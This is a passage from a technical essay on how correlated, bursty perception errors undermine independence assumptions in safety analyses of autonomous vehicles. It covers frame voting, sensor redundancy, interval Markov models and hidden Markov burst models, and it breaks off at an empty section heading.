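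Zhang, Chong and Youcef-Toumi (2023), in *How Does Perception Affect Safety*, calculate the probability that a robot arm hits the hand of a person working beside it. The robot slows down once its camera detects the hand. They write $m$ for the number of frames that the detector can process before the robot has used up its safe travel distance, and they assume explicitly that frames are independent. When the robot is on a collision course, the probability of a collision is then

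$$P_c = (1 - \text{recall})^m,$$

where recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Averaging this probability over many distances, speeds and directions gives their two safety measures, one for critical situations and one for all situations.

Under this formula, a faster detector is safer because it increases $m$. With a recall of 95%, doubling the number of frames from five to ten reduces $P_c$ from about 3 in 10 million to about 1 in 10 trillion. However, frames taken closer together are more alike. If bursts of misses last as long as in the 80% chain regardless of frame rate, doubling the rate only reduces the probability of missing every frame in the same half second from 2.0% to 1.8%.

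Zhang and colleagues use their measures to evaluate a method that processes only the relevant part of each image. It shortened the detector's computing time by up to 30% with a small loss of accuracy, and for one baseline detector it reduced the two collision measures by 11% and 14%. By their formula, this gain comes from the additional frames, so it would probably be smaller if the misses were correlated. They tested on 79 videos with 243,076 frames, so they could have used the observed sequences of misses instead of assuming independence. But they had kept only videos in which the baseline detector found at least half of the objects, which removes some of the most persistent failures.

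Another independence assumption is that perception errors occur independently of the traffic situation. In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) estimate an automated vehicle's mean time between failures (here, collisions) by multiplying the rate of perception errors, $\lambda_p$, by the probability $p_S$ of being in a situation where such an error would cause a collision. For driving in lane on German highways, they conclude that a mean time of a million hours between collisions requires an error rate below $10^{-5}$.

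The product is exact if errors are as common in dangerous situations as in harmless ones. Otherwise a covariance has to be added:

$$E[\lambda_p\, p_S] = E[\lambda_p]\,E[p_S] + \mathrm{Cov}(\lambda_p, p_S).$$

Suppose it rains during 10% of driving time, and rain makes errors ten times as common and dangerous situations three times as common. The true collision rate is then about 1.7 times the product of the average error rate and the average rate of dangerous situations. The discrepancy is much smaller than in the five-frame calculation because the model multiplies two quantities instead of raising one to the fifth power. Oboril and colleagues reduce it further by calculating the product separately for each speed range and type of driving and then adding the results.

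The highway analysis leaves out false detections. In its traffic data, a false detection had noticeable consequences only if it caused more than one second of continuous emergency braking. Such braking again requires many errors in a row, so its probability depends on how long false detections last.

### Majority votes over frames

A common way to suppress occasional errors is to combine several frames, for example by accepting an object if the network detects it in at least three of the last five. If misses are independent and occur in 5% of frames, this vote misses the object only when three or more of five frames fail:

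$$\binom{5}{3} 0.05^3 \cdot 0.95^2 + \binom{5}{4} 0.05^4 \cdot 0.95 + 0.05^5 \approx 0.12\%.$$

If errors were independent, the vote would make the network 43 times more reliable. With the 80% chain, the vote fails 4.5% of the time, almost as often as a single frame. With the mixture of easy and difficult approaches, it fails 4.7% of the time. In both cases, the vote corrects few errors because most of the other frames contain the same error. A vote still removes flicker, such as the single-frame misses that Hosoya and colleagues studied.

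Voting over frames that are further apart could help in the chain but not in the mixture. In the chain, the correlation between two frames one second apart is only 0.09, so a later frame is almost a new chance to detect the vehicle. In the mixture, the correlation is 0.64 however long the car waits, because the sun stays low for the whole approach. Waiting also uses up distance: five frames taken one second apart span four seconds, in which a car travelling at 7.9 m/s covers nearly 32 m, more than the 19.65 m between it and the stopped vehicle at the critical moment. Models that include the persistent condition as a separate variable can represent both cases. Effective sample size is the number of independent frames that a correlated set is equivalent to.

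### Multiplying the failure rates of sensors

The same question arises when several sensors observe one scene. If a camera and a radar each miss the stopped vehicle in 5% of frames and their errors are independent, both miss it in 0.25%. Multiplying the rates is more attractive when the required failure rate is lower, because it reduces both the predicted number of failures and the amount of testing needed.

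The best-known version of this argument comes from Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and automated driving systems. Its paper *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) sets a target of one accident caused by a sensing mistake per billion hours of driving. Testing this directly would take more than a billion hours, or a year of recordings from 3.3 million cars. The paper instead proposes three subsystems, each developed separately and using a different technology. The car treats a situation as safe if at least two of them classify it as not dangerous.

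Mobileye's researchers do not require full independence. They call the errors of two subsystems "one side $c$-approximate independent" if

$$P(\text{both fail}) \leq c \cdot P(\text{first fails}) \cdot P(\text{second fails}).$$

Suppose each of the three subsystems overlooks a danger with probability at most $p$, and any two of them both overlook it with probability at most $cp^2$. Setting $c = 1$ covers independent errors, and a larger $c$ allows some dependence. The majority overlooks a danger only if at least two subsystems do, and there are three pairs, so this happens with probability at most $3cp^2$. The same bound applies to reporting a danger that does not exist, so the total is at most $6cp^2$. If $p$ is about $10^{-5}$ and $c$ is small, the total is around the target of $10^{-9}$. Each subsystem then needs testing on the order of $10^5$ examples instead of $10^9$.

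The paper gives physical reasons for a small $c$. Radar works well in bad weather but can react to irrelevant metal objects, whereas a camera has trouble with bad weather but not with metal objects. Fog, rain and snow affect both cameras and LiDAR, but the researchers expect the camera to miss objects and the LiDAR to report ghost objects caused by particles in the air. They also expect a car to drive slowly in heavy fog, which makes an unnecessary emergency stop less dangerous. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020), written for Intel, likewise argues that redundancy and different types of sensor can reduce the chance of a sensing failure. That is hard to dispute as long as the errors are not identical, but the size of the reduction depends on $c$, which the Mobileye paper does not measure.

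A correlation that looks negligible can make $c$ very large. If two subsystems both fail with probability $p$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, both fail together with probability $p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$. Dividing by $p^2$ gives

$$c = 1 + \rho\,\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

With $p = 10^{-5}$ and $\rho = 0.01$, $c$ is about 1,000, so the bound $6cp^2$ rises to $6 \times 10^{-7}$, which is 600 times the target.

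Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, reach the same conclusion by estimating how much test data is needed. They estimate that showing directly that a perception system is safer than a human driver would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled frames. With two subsystems whose errors are independent, the estimate falls to 52 million, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.01, it is 37 billion. Redundancy keeps most of its benefit only if the correlation is about as small as the subsystems' failure rate.

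In tests on pairs of small image classifiers, two networks that recognised handwritten letters had correlated errors ($\rho \approx 0.58$) even when they had different training data, architectures and starting weights. On a set of small colour photographs, the correlation was 0.65. Training the networks to avoid each other's mistakes brought the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from over 91% to about 72%. In a group of five networks with an error rate of about 8% each, all five were wrong on about 4% of letters. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong on only a few letters in a million.

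These are simple tasks, and networks that see the same image share its ambiguities, so the results provide little evidence about a camera and a radar. Gottschalk and colleagues tested a slightly closer comparison by giving five networks views of three-dimensional digits from different angles. The average correlation fell to about 0.25, which supports Mobileye's argument for varied sensors but is still far above 0.01.

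Real sensors share causes of failure too. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the algorithms for both radar and LiDAR sometimes have difficulty separating stationary objects from the background, which makes it more likely that both miss one at the same time. If both miss the stopped vehicle in the running example, a two-out-of-three vote would reject a correct detection by the camera. Using sensors with different physics does not remove this shared cause, because it lies in how the software processes the signals.

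*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) treats independence as reasonable for some isolated conditions, such as direct sunlight that blinds a camera while the radar still measures distances. The assumption fails for software faults that freeze or delay data before the system combines it, and for calibration faults, which shift the sensors' positions relative to one another while each sensor appears healthy.

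The effects of shared causes and long bursts compound. Suppose the camera and a second sensor each miss 1% of frames on easy approaches and 81% on the difficult 5% of approaches. If unrelated conditions make approaches difficult for each sensor, both miss all five frames in about 0.03% of approaches. If one condition affects both, they do so in 0.6%, 20 times as often. The second sensor then reduces the probability of a crash only from 1.7% to 0.6%.

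Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing that the correlation between sensors is low enough takes about as much data as testing the complete system directly, because joint failures of good subsystems are as rare as failures of the system itself. Detecting a strong dependence takes much less data. In the example with one shared condition, both sensors miss the vehicle in 3.3% of frames, compared with 0.25% if their errors were independent. A developer who checked one frame from each of 300 approaches would expect about ten joint misses with the shared condition and fewer than one with independent errors.

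## Error rates that depend on the system's state

A single miss rate for a whole drive averages over distances where the network rarely fails and distances where it often does. The first remedy is to divide the possible states into regions and measure a separate error rate in each. For the braking car, the regions are bands of distance to the stopped vehicle, and the calculation uses the rate for the car's current band.

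### From a table to a Markov chain

Each band gets its own row in the table $\alpha$, which Watson and colleagues fill by counting the network's outputs on labelled data. Together with the controller and the dynamics, the table gives the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$:

$$P(s' \mid s) = \sum_{y \in O(s, s')} \alpha(s)(y),$$

where $O(s, s')$ is the set of outputs that make the vehicle move from $s$ to $s'$. Suppose the car in the running example is 19.65 m from the stopped vehicle and travelling at 7.9 m/s. If the network detects the vehicle, the car brakes gently and is travelling at 7.7 m/s one frame later. If the network misses it, the car speeds up to 8.2 m/s. With a miss rate of 5% in this band, the first transition has a probability of 95% and the second 5%.

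When several outputs have the same effect, the probability of that effect is the sum of their probabilities. In an example by Badithela and colleagues, a car approaches a pedestrian standing on the pavement. At each step the network reports a pedestrian with probability 10/15, some other object with probability 2/15, and nothing with probability 3/15. Either of the first two reports makes a fast car slow down by one unit, so it slows down with probability 12/15, or 80%.

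A model checker multiplies these probabilities along each path and adds up the paths that satisfy the requirement. A car that starts at the highest speed, 10 units, must slow down at ten steps in a row to stop at the right place. At the last step only the report "pedestrian" will do, so it stops with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{12}{15}\right)^9 \cdot \tfrac{10}{15} \approx 0.09.$$

Badithela and colleagues give this product as 0.895, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point. The multiplication assumes that the network classifies the same motionless pedestrian independently at every step. If it gave the same answer each time, the car would stop with probability 10/15, or 67%.

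In 2023, researchers applied this construction to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the centre line. TaxiNet uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle between its heading and the line. The researchers sorted the distances into five classes and the angles into three, and filled the table from 11,108 labelled images. They calculated the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway or turn too far, and confidence intervals for these probabilities. The intervals cover at most four time steps, because longer periods exceeded a two-hour computing limit. The analysis assumes that the test images for each state are independent draws from the same distribution that the aircraft will meet in operation.

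### From single rates to intervals

Cleaveland and colleagues give two reasons why the error rates in such a table can be wrong. The sample is finite, so the observed rate differs from the true one. The true rate also changes within a distance band, because an obstacle at 30 m is harder to detect than one at 25 m. They point out that the TaxiNet analysis dealt only with the first problem. Badithela and colleagues' later work, which gives each distance its own confusion matrix, dealt with neither. Cleaveland and colleagues' method replaces each rate with an interval that should contain every true rate in the band.

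The method first divides the states into bands, either of equal width or with equal numbers of frames. It then calculates a Clopper-Pearson interval for each band. If the network missed the obstacle in $k$ of $n$ frames, the interval runs from $p_-$ to $p_+$, where

$$P(X \geq k \mid p_-) = \frac{\alpha}{2}, \qquad P(X \leq k \mid p_+) = \frac{\alpha}{2},$$

and $X$ is the number of misses in $n$ independent frames. ($\alpha$ here is the permitted probability of error, not the table.) This interval contains the true average rate with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. The model is sound only if all the intervals are correct at once, so Cleaveland and colleagues divide the permitted error among the bands. For 95% confidence in a model with 20 bands, each interval may be wrong with probability 0.25%. If the network missed the obstacle in 50 of 1,000 frames in one band, the interval for that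 band runs from about 3.2% to 7.4%. An interval for this band alone, at 95% confidence, would run from 3.7% to 6.5%.

The next step allows for changes in the error rate within the band. Cleaveland and colleagues fit a logistic regression, an S-shaped curve, to the detections at all distances. They then extend the interval at both ends by $\delta$, the difference between the curve's highest and lowest values within the band. The original interval contains the average rate, and if the curve captures the change correctly, no rate in the band differs from the average by more than $\delta$, so the extended interval contains every rate in the band. In the example, if the fitted miss rate rises from 4% to 6% across the band, $\delta$ is two percentage points and the interval becomes 1.2% to 9.4%.

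Narrower bands have a smaller $\delta$, but they contain fewer frames, so their Clopper-Pearson intervals are wider. They also make the model larger and slower to check.

When the table contains intervals, the Markov chain becomes an interval Markov decision process. In this model, each transition probability is known only to lie in a range, and some steps involve a choice with no assigned probability. These choices arise because a discrete state covers a range of distances and speeds, so the same output can lead to several next states. The model checker tries every choice and every permitted probability, and reports the lowest and highest probability that the system stays safe.

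Cleaveland and colleagues prove that these two numbers enclose the true probability:

$$P_{\min} \leq P_{\text{safe}} \leq P_{\max} \quad \text{with confidence at least } 1 - \alpha_{MC},$$

where $\alpha_{MC}$ is the permitted error for the whole model. The proof starts from one true state. The network detects the obstacle with some probability, and each of its two outputs leads to one next state. If the band's interval contains the detection probability and the model of the car's motion includes both next states, the model covers everything the real system can do in that step. By the division of the permitted error among the bands, all the intervals are correct together with the stated confidence.

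The theorem assumes that $\delta$ is at least as large as the true variation within each band. Cleaveland and colleagues state this assumption and write that it largely held in their case studies. The definitions also assume that the detection probability depends only on the present state. In the proof, the noise that determines whether a given state leads to a detection does not depend on earlier frames.

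### Tests of the interval method

Cleaveland and colleagues first replaced the detector with a simulated one whose detection probability they knew. This probability fell with distance along a logistic curve and was 50% at 35 m. A car started 50 m from an obstacle at 20 m/s and had to stop at least 5 m short of it. Their bounds contained the observed safety rate for every band width. Without the extension by $\delta$, the bounds were correct only for very narrow bands. Extending the intervals by only 70% of $\delta$ was also enough, so the full method had some margin in this test. However, the simulated detector sampled each frame independently at a given distance, so the test satisfied conditional independence by construction.

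The second test used YOLO11, a neural network for object detection, in the driving simulator CARLA. The researchers drove towards a red Toyota Prius 500 times at a constant 6 m/s, starting about 210 m away. The resulting 181,000 frames were the data for the model. To measure the true risk, they then ran the braking controller 500 times from 50 m at 20 m/s. The car crashed in 330 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.70 for the probability of a collision.

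| Method | Did its bounds contain the observed rate? |
|---|---|
| Intervals extended by $\delta$ | At every band width |
| Intervals without the extension | Only for narrow bands |
| Single rates without intervals | Never |
| Confidence interval of the logistic curve | Not for narrow bands |

The last method in the table uses the fitted curve directly. It did well in the first test because the true rates there followed exactly this kind of curve. The true rates in CARLA did not, and the curve's confidence interval accounts only for uncertainty in its parameters, not for the possibility that its shape is wrong.

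In these studies, only the CARLA runs compare the bounds with a real detector in a closed loop, where dependence between frames could have made the bounds fail. The runs are still a mild test. Each run contributed about 360 frames, one every 0.6 m, so a band 5 m wide contains some 4,300 frames from 500 runs, or eight or nine per run. The Clopper-Pearson formula treats all 4,300 as independent. If the detector gave the same output throughout a band in each run, the band would hold only as much information as 500 independent frames, and a correct interval would be about three times as wide.

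The high crash rate also makes it harder to detect a false assumption of independence. A car that crashes in two runs out of three probably has many misses at the distances that matter, and dependence has less effect when misses are common. If each miss has an 80% chance of being followed by another, five misses in a row are about seven times as likely as under independence when the overall miss rate is 50%, and 65,536 times as likely when it is 5%. A developer would want to know whether the method works at the lower miss rate, where collisions are rare, but 500 runs would probably contain too few collisions to check it.

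The scene was also uniform. The researchers name only one obstacle, so a vehicle colour that the network handles badly could not make errors more likely on one approach than on another.

### Checking the table in a new environment

A table of error rates measured in one environment may be wrong in another. Peper and colleagues build an interval Markov decision process in a similar way and add a step that measures how well the model fits new conditions. Their 2025 conference abstract mentions both offline and online validation, but the procedure they describe is offline. Developers collect trajectories in the new environment and then decide how far to trust the old guarantee there.

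The first two steps establish, with confidence $1 - \alpha$ in the data, that the system satisfies its requirement with probability at least $1 - \beta$. For the new environment, the method counts how often each output occurs in each discrete state. It adds one to the count for every possible output, and the results define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each set of output probabilities is given the data. The method then draws many sets of probabilities from this distribution and calculates the share that fall inside the old intervals. This share is the confidence that the old model still describes the state, and the median over all states is the confidence for the whole system.

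Peper and colleagues tested this with a simulated agent that moved towards a waypoint whose position it could only estimate. In the original environment, the agent always succeeded, and the median confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78. When they shifted the position estimates by 2.45 to 3 units, success rates fell to between 2.5% and 50.5%, and the confidence was zero in all ten cases. The method thus separated the two groups perfectly, but the researchers tested only large shifts because they could not establish whether smaller ones lay outside the model.

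The median is a weak choice for a safety argument, because up to half the states can fit badly without affecting it. For the braking car, these could be the states near the critical distance. Peper and colleagues also consider the lowest confidence over all states, and their theorem about new environments covers this stricter measure. They prefer the median in practice because states with few data points would otherwise dominate the result.

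The method compares how often each output occurs in each state, so it cannot detect a change in the order of the outputs. A network with independent misses and one with 80% repeats would produce the same expected counts if both missed 5% of frames in every band. A model built from the first network would appear to fit the second, although long bursts of misses are far more common in the second.

Neither of Peper and colleagues' experiments could reveal this problem. In one, the waypoint estimates had random noise independent from step to step. In the other, a network estimated a toy car's position on a hill from images with added random pixel noise. The researchers sampled 100 images in each of 1,008 states and treated the images as independent. The guarantee that the car would reach the top with probability 0.9991 applied to starting states from which it was already moving quickly towards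 a nearby goal.

### When the state does not explain the errors

All these methods multiply transition probabilities, so they assume errors are conditionally independent given the discrete state. The discrete state contains less information than the true state, which can break this assumption in two ways.

The bands may be too coarse. The simulated detector in Cleaveland and colleagues' first test has a miss rate of 38% at 30 m and 62% at 40 m. Suppose that half of all cars follow another vehicle at a steady 30 m and the other half at 40 m, and that both distances fall into one band. A miss then makes it more likely that the car is at 40 m, and so that the next frame will also be a miss. Five misses in a row have a probability of 5.1%, compared with 3.1% if misses are independent and occur at the band's average rate of 50%. Extending the interval by $\delta$ covers this case, because the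 interval then includes miss rates up to about 75%, and the model checker may use that rate in every frame.

However, the extension relies on a logistic curve, which is too smooth to reproduce the narrow dips in confidence that Hosoya and colleagues found at particular object sizes. As a result, $\delta$ would be too small at the corresponding distances.

Conditions missing from the model are a harder problem. In the earlier example of easy and difficult approaches, if the two miss rates apply at every distance, every distance band in the table shows only their average, 5%. The model then gives five misses in a row the same probability as if errors were independent. Narrower bands do not help, because distance does not cause the difference, and more data only makes the 5% estimate more precise. An analyst who can identify the condition can build a separate table for each case, as Watson and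 colleagues do for bright and dark lighting.

### How much of a burst distance can explain

Some clustering of errors comes from the state alone. Suppose the network misses the stopped vehicle in 21% of the first 10 frames of an approach, when the car is far away, and in 1% of the next 40. The average miss rate is still 5%. Even if errors are conditionally independent given the state, about 18% of misses are followed by another miss, compared with 5% if every frame had the average rate. An analyst who looked only at the sequence of outputs would see clustering that a table of error rates by state fully explains.

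A state-dependent table of miss rates predicts long bursts of misses only where the network misses the object most of the time, such as at the limit of its range. If errors are conditionally independent given the state, a burst in a band with miss rate $p$ continues with probability $p$ at each frame, so it lasts $1/(1-p)$ frames on average while the car stays in the band. A miss rate of 21% gives an average burst of 1.3 frames. For an average of five frames, the network would have to miss the vehicle in 80% of all frames in that band.

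The table can also make a collision appear less likely than a single average rate would. If the five critical frames fall in the near band, the probability of missing all of them is $0.01^5$, or 1 in 10 billion, instead of 3.1 in 10 million. That figure is correct if errors are conditionally independent. Otherwise, the more accurate rates make the prediction worse, because raising a smaller rate to the fifth power increases the effect of ignoring persistence.

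Recordings allow a simple test of conditional independence. Within each narrow distance band, the share of misses that directly follow another miss should equal the band's miss rate, apart from random variation. If the network misses 5% of frames in a band but 60% of those misses follow another miss, distance alone does not explain the errors. Cleaveland and colleagues could have made this comparison, because they recorded whole approaches with eight or nine consecutive frames per run in each 5 m band. They do not report it, and neither do Badithela and colleagues, Peper and colleagues, or the TaxiNet analysis.

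### Whether wide intervals make up for this

Defenders of interval models can argue that the bounds are wide enough to cover moderate dependence between errors. The model checker can apply the highest permitted miss rate in every frame, which resembles a run of correlated errors more than a single rate does. The bounds remain correct if the probability of a miss stays inside the interval regardless of what happened in earlier frames. The CARLA result is consistent with this argument, because the extended intervals contained the observed rate even though the frames came from continuous drives.

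The extended interval leaves only a small margin when errors are rare. In the band with 50 misses in 1,000 frames, its upper end was 9.4%. The probability of five misses in a row would then be at most $0.094^5$, or about 7 in a million, which is 24 times the probability under independence. But in a chain where 80% of misses are followed by another miss, such a run occurs in 2% of approaches, nearly 2,800 times the bound. The upper end of the interval would have to be 46% for the bound to reach 2%.

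Wider bands would provide more protection but make the guarantee much less precise. In Peper and colleagues' waypoint example, enlarging the cells from 0.75 to 1.0 units reduced the guaranteed probability of success from 69.5% to 3.6%. The protection also shrinks as the analysis improves, because additional frames narrow the Clopper-Pearson intervals and narrower bands reduce $\delta$. Neither adjustment depends on how long bursts last, so whether an interval is wide enough to account for them depends on how much data the developer collected and how finely they divided the states.

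## Models in which a persistent condition drives the errors

A table of error rates by distance cannot reproduce long bursts of misses caused by something other than distance. To model that cause, the analyst can add a variable, the mode, with values such as "clear" and "glare". For each mode, the analyst specifies how often the network fails and how likely the mode is to change before the next frame. If nobody observes the mode directly, the result is a hidden Markov model, in which the current state of an unobserved Markov chain determines the probability of each output.

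### The Gilbert-Elliott channel

The idea comes from communications engineering. Noise on a line flips some of the bits in a digital message, and the classical theory treats each flip as independent. But radio static and switching equipment produce errors in bursts, and Gilbert's *Capacity of a Burst-Noise Channel* (1960) notes that independent trials fail to simulate them. Gilbert's model instead gives the line two modes. In the good mode every bit arrives correctly, and in the bad mode each bit flips with a fixed probability. The model has only three parameters, which are the bad mode's error rate and the probabilities of entering and leaving that mode. Elliott's *Estimates of Error Rates for Codes on Burst-Noise Channels* (1963) reports that the model closely approximates certain telephone circuits.

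Elliott's generalisation, now known as the Gilbert-Elliott channel, also allows errors in the good mode. *The Binary Regenerative Channel* (1968) explains how this changes the pattern of errors. In Gilbert's model, the gaps between successive errors are independent because every error shows that the line is in the bad mode. In Elliott's model, the length of each gap depends on the length of the previous gap. A camera that occasionally misses a vehicle in clear conditions needs Elliott's version. Two misses close together suggest glare, so the next miss will probably follow soon.

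Applied to perception, the model has a miss rate $p_G$ in the good mode and $p_B$ in the bad mode. At each frame, the mode switches from good to bad with probability $q$ and from bad to good with probability $r$. The share of time in the bad mode is $q/(q+r)$, and each bad period lasts $1/r$ frames on average. The two-state chain of detections and misses is the special case $p_G = 0$, $p_B = 1$, in which the mode and the output coincide.

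A model can have more than two modes, but it always switches between them abruptly. LNTwww's *Burst Error Channels*, an online teaching text, notes that real interference changes smoothly and that fixed modes only approximate it. The same applies to a camera as the sun slowly moves out of view.

### Five misses in a row

In the earlier example, easy and difficult approaches had miss rates of 1% and 81%, and the rate stayed the same for a whole approach. Now suppose the condition can change during the approach. The car spends 5% of its time in the bad mode, and each stay there lasts 20 frames, or two seconds, on average. Then $r = 0.05$ and $q \approx 0.0026$, so a stay in the good mode lasts 38 seconds on average. The overall miss rate is still 5%.

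Let $g_t$ be the probability that the network has missed the vehicle in each of the first $t$ frames and the mode is now good, and $b_t$ the same with the mode now bad. The first frame gives $g_1 = 0.95 \times 0.01 = 0.0095$ and $b_1 = 0.05 \times 0.81 = 0.0405$. Each further frame allows the mode to change and then multiplies by the miss rate of the new mode:

$$g_{t+1} = 0.01\,\big[(1-q)\,g_t + r\,b_t\big], \qquad b_{t+1} = 0.81\,\big[q\,g_t + (1-r)\,b_t\big].$$

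| Consecutive misses | Probability | Share of this in the bad mode | Chance that the next frame is also a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0500 | 81% | 63% |
| 2 | 0.0313 | 99.6% | 77% |
| 3 | 0.0240 | 99.9% | 77% |
| 4 | 0.0185 | 99.9% | 77% |
| 5 | 0.0142 | 99.9% | 77% |

Five misses in a row therefore have a probability of about 1.4%, compared with 1.7% when the condition lasts for the whole approach and 0.00003% when errors are independent. The probability is not very sensitive to the average length of a bad spell, rising from 1.1% at 10 frames to 1.6% at 40 frames. It is almost proportional to the share of time in the bad mode, so the analyst needs to know that share more accurately than the spell length.

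### Why the misses alone are not a Markov chain

An analyst who sees only the outputs might fit the simpler two-state chain to the same data. In this data a miss follows 63% of misses, so the chain would put the probability of five misses in a row at

$$0.05 \times 0.626^4 \approx 0.0077,$$

about half the correct figure. The gap widens for longer runs. For the 14 consecutive misses that cause a crash with Salay and colleagues' tracker, the chain gives 0.011% and the two-mode model 0.13%, which is 12 times as much.

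The simple chain fails because the next output depends on more than the current one. After a detection and then a miss, the network misses the next frame 39% of the time, because the single miss might have occurred in clear conditions. After two misses, it misses the next frame 77% of the time, because the mode is almost certainly bad. The simple chain's 63% is an average of these two cases, so it is too high after one miss and too low after two.

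The two models differ more after a detection within a bad spell. The simple chain treats any detection as a return to normal, after which a miss has a probability of 2%. In the two-mode model, a miss follows the sequence "miss, detection" 31% of the time, because the glare can persist after a successful frame. The pattern "miss, detection, miss" therefore begins at about one frame in 173, compared with one in 2,700 under the simple chain. An analyst can check whether the simple chain is adequate by counting this pattern in a recording of a few thousand frames.

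Using the last two outputs instead of one improves the chain's estimate of the probability of five misses in a row to 1.41%, close to the correct 1.42%. But the chain still ignores older outputs. After two misses followed by two detections, the probability that the next frame is a miss is 27% in the two-mode model and 1.4% in this chain. No fixed number of past outputs reproduces the two-mode model exactly, because every earlier frame gives some evidence about the mode.

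### Adding the mode to the safety model

The misses and the mode together do form a Markov chain, which makes the safety calculation straightforward. The analyst combines each state $s$ of the vehicle with each mode $z$ into a pair $(s, z)$ and gives each mode its own table of output probabilities, $\alpha_z$. Let $T(z' \mid z)$ be the probability that the mode changes from $z$ to $z'$. As before, $O(s, s')$ contains the outputs that make the vehicle move from $s$ to $s'$. Then

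$$P\big((s', z') \mid (s, z)\big) = T(z' \mid z) \sum_{y \in O(s, s')} \alpha_z(s)(y).$$

This is the product construction. A model checker can process the resulting Markov chain like any other, even though the car cannot observe one of its variables.

For the five critical frames of the running example, the vehicle's state only needs to record the number of consecutive misses, from zero to five, so the product with the two modes has 12 states. The probability of a crash is about 1 in 100,000 if the mode is good at the first critical frame and 28% if it is bad. Weighting these by the probabilities of the two modes, 95% and 5%, gives the 1.4% again. A developer can use the separate figures to decide whether to keep the car off the road in low sun.

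With $|S|$ vehicle states and $|Z|$ modes, the product has $|S| \times |Z|$ states and up to $|Z|^2$ times as many transitions. Two modes add little computation, but the number of modes grows quickly when several conditions can occur together. Glare, rain and a dirty lens, each present or absent, make eight modes and up to 64 times the transitions. A condition that cannot change during an approach, such as the colour of the stopped vehicle, takes less computation because the analyst can check each colour separately and average the results.

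The formula multiplies the mode's transition probability by the vehicle's, so it holds only if the mode changes independently of the vehicle's motion. Independence is reasonable for a passing cloud but wrong for glare that begins when the car turns towards the sun. Making $T$ depend on $s$ fixes this without adding states.

A second assumption, which is harder to remove, is that errors are conditionally independent given both the vehicle's state and the mode. This is much weaker than independence given the state alone, but it can still fail because neighbouring frames are similar. If the network's errors are also correlated within a spell of glare, multiplying the per-frame error probabilities understates the probability of a long burst of errors.

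### A controller that cannot see the mode

A finished controller can be checked even if the car cannot measure the mode. Designing one automatically does require the car to measure it, because a design tool chooses the action with the highest probability of safety in each state, and each state of the product model includes the mode. The tool might choose to drive at 30 km/h in the bad mode and 40 km/h in the good one. A car that cannot measure glare cannot follow this rule, so the calculated probability is only an upper limit on what the car can achieve.

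The correct formulation is a partially observable Markov decision process, a model in which the controller chooses its actions using only what it has observed. Everything useful in those observations about the mode fits into one number, the probability $\beta$ that the mode is bad. At each frame the car first allows for a possible change of mode, which gives $\beta^- = (1-r)\,\beta + q\,(1-\beta)$. It then applies Bayes' rule. After a miss, for example,

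$$\beta' = \frac{p_B\,\beta^-}{p_B\,\beta^- + p_G\,(1-\beta^-)}.$$

In the example, one miss raises the probability from 5% to 81%, and a detection in the next frame lowers it to 39%. Trackers that estimate how detectable an object currently is use a similar calculation.

Before the first detection, however, a miss produces the same output as an empty road, so the network's output provides no evidence of a bad mode as the car approaches the stopped vehicle in glare. The calculation helps only when there is already reason to expect an object. It also complicates the design problem, because $\beta$ can take any value between 0 and 1 and the finite product no longer suffices. The designer has to round $\beta$ or restrict the controller to a short history of outputs.

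Another option is to measure the condition, for instance with a light sensor. The model should then include the sensor's errors too, because if the sensor wrongly indicates good light, the car will drive too fast for its camera to work reliably.

### Estimating the modes from recordings

If testers have labelled each frame as clear or glare, estimating the parameters is a matter of counting. Without labels, the usual method is the Baum-Welch algorithm, which is the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm applied to hidden Markov models. It begins with a guess at the miss rates and switching probabilities. Using the whole recording, including later frames, it calculates the probability $w_t$ that frame $t$ was in the bad mode and the probability of a switch between each pair of frames. It then re-estimates the parameters as weighted counts. With $m_t = 1$ for a miss and 0 for a detection,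 the new miss rate for the bad mode is

$$\hat{p}_B = \frac{\sum_t w_t\, m_t}{\sum_t w_t},$$

and the new value of $r$ is the expected number of switches from bad to good divided by the expected number of frames from which such a switch could occur. The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

The example's parameters, taken as the current guess, illustrate how the weights work. In a three-frame recording with a miss between two detections, the middle frame has a 19% probability of being in the bad mode, so it counts mostly towards the good mode's miss rate. If all three frames are misses, the middle frame's probability of being in the bad mode is over 99.9%.

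No round of the algorithm makes the data less probable under the model, but the algorithm can settle on estimates that are only locally best. The standard precaution is to start from several random guesses. Listo Zec, Mohammadiha and Schliep did this for a more complicated model of position errors in *Statistical Sensor Modelling for Autonomous Driving Using Autoregressive Input-Output HMMs* (2018). The second step of the algorithm has no closed formula for that model's switching probabilities, and replacing the original search procedure with Adam, a common gradient method, made training 30 times faster.

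Bad spells are rare, so a long recording can contain little information about them. In the example, a good spell and a bad spell together last 400 frames on average, so a recording of 10,000 frames, or nearly 17 minutes, contains about 25 bad spells. Even with every frame labelled correctly, the estimate of the average length of a bad spell would have a standard error of about 20%.

The analyst also has to choose the number of modes. A model of misses with $K$ modes has $K$ miss rates and $K(K-1)$ free switching probabilities, which makes 4 parameters for two modes and 16 for four. More modes always fit the training data at least as well, so two common criteria, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, penalize each parameter. Listo Zec and colleagues report, however, that these criteria often favour hidden Markov models that are too complex. The researchers chose the number of modes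 by training on a smaller, separate dataset and comparing the generated errors with real ones, partly by eye. Three to five modes were usually sufficient, and they used four.

For a safety analysis, the comparison should focus on long error bursts in recordings not used for the fit, because a model can match ordinary frames well and still get the dangerous ones wrong. The fitted modes also need not correspond to anything physical, and one "bad mode" may combine glare, occlusion and unusual vehicles. The estimate that this mode is active 5% of the time then applies only to roads and seasons like those in the recordings. If the mode is known to be glare, an analyst can estimate its share of time in another city from how often the sun is low there.

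### Spells that are not geometric

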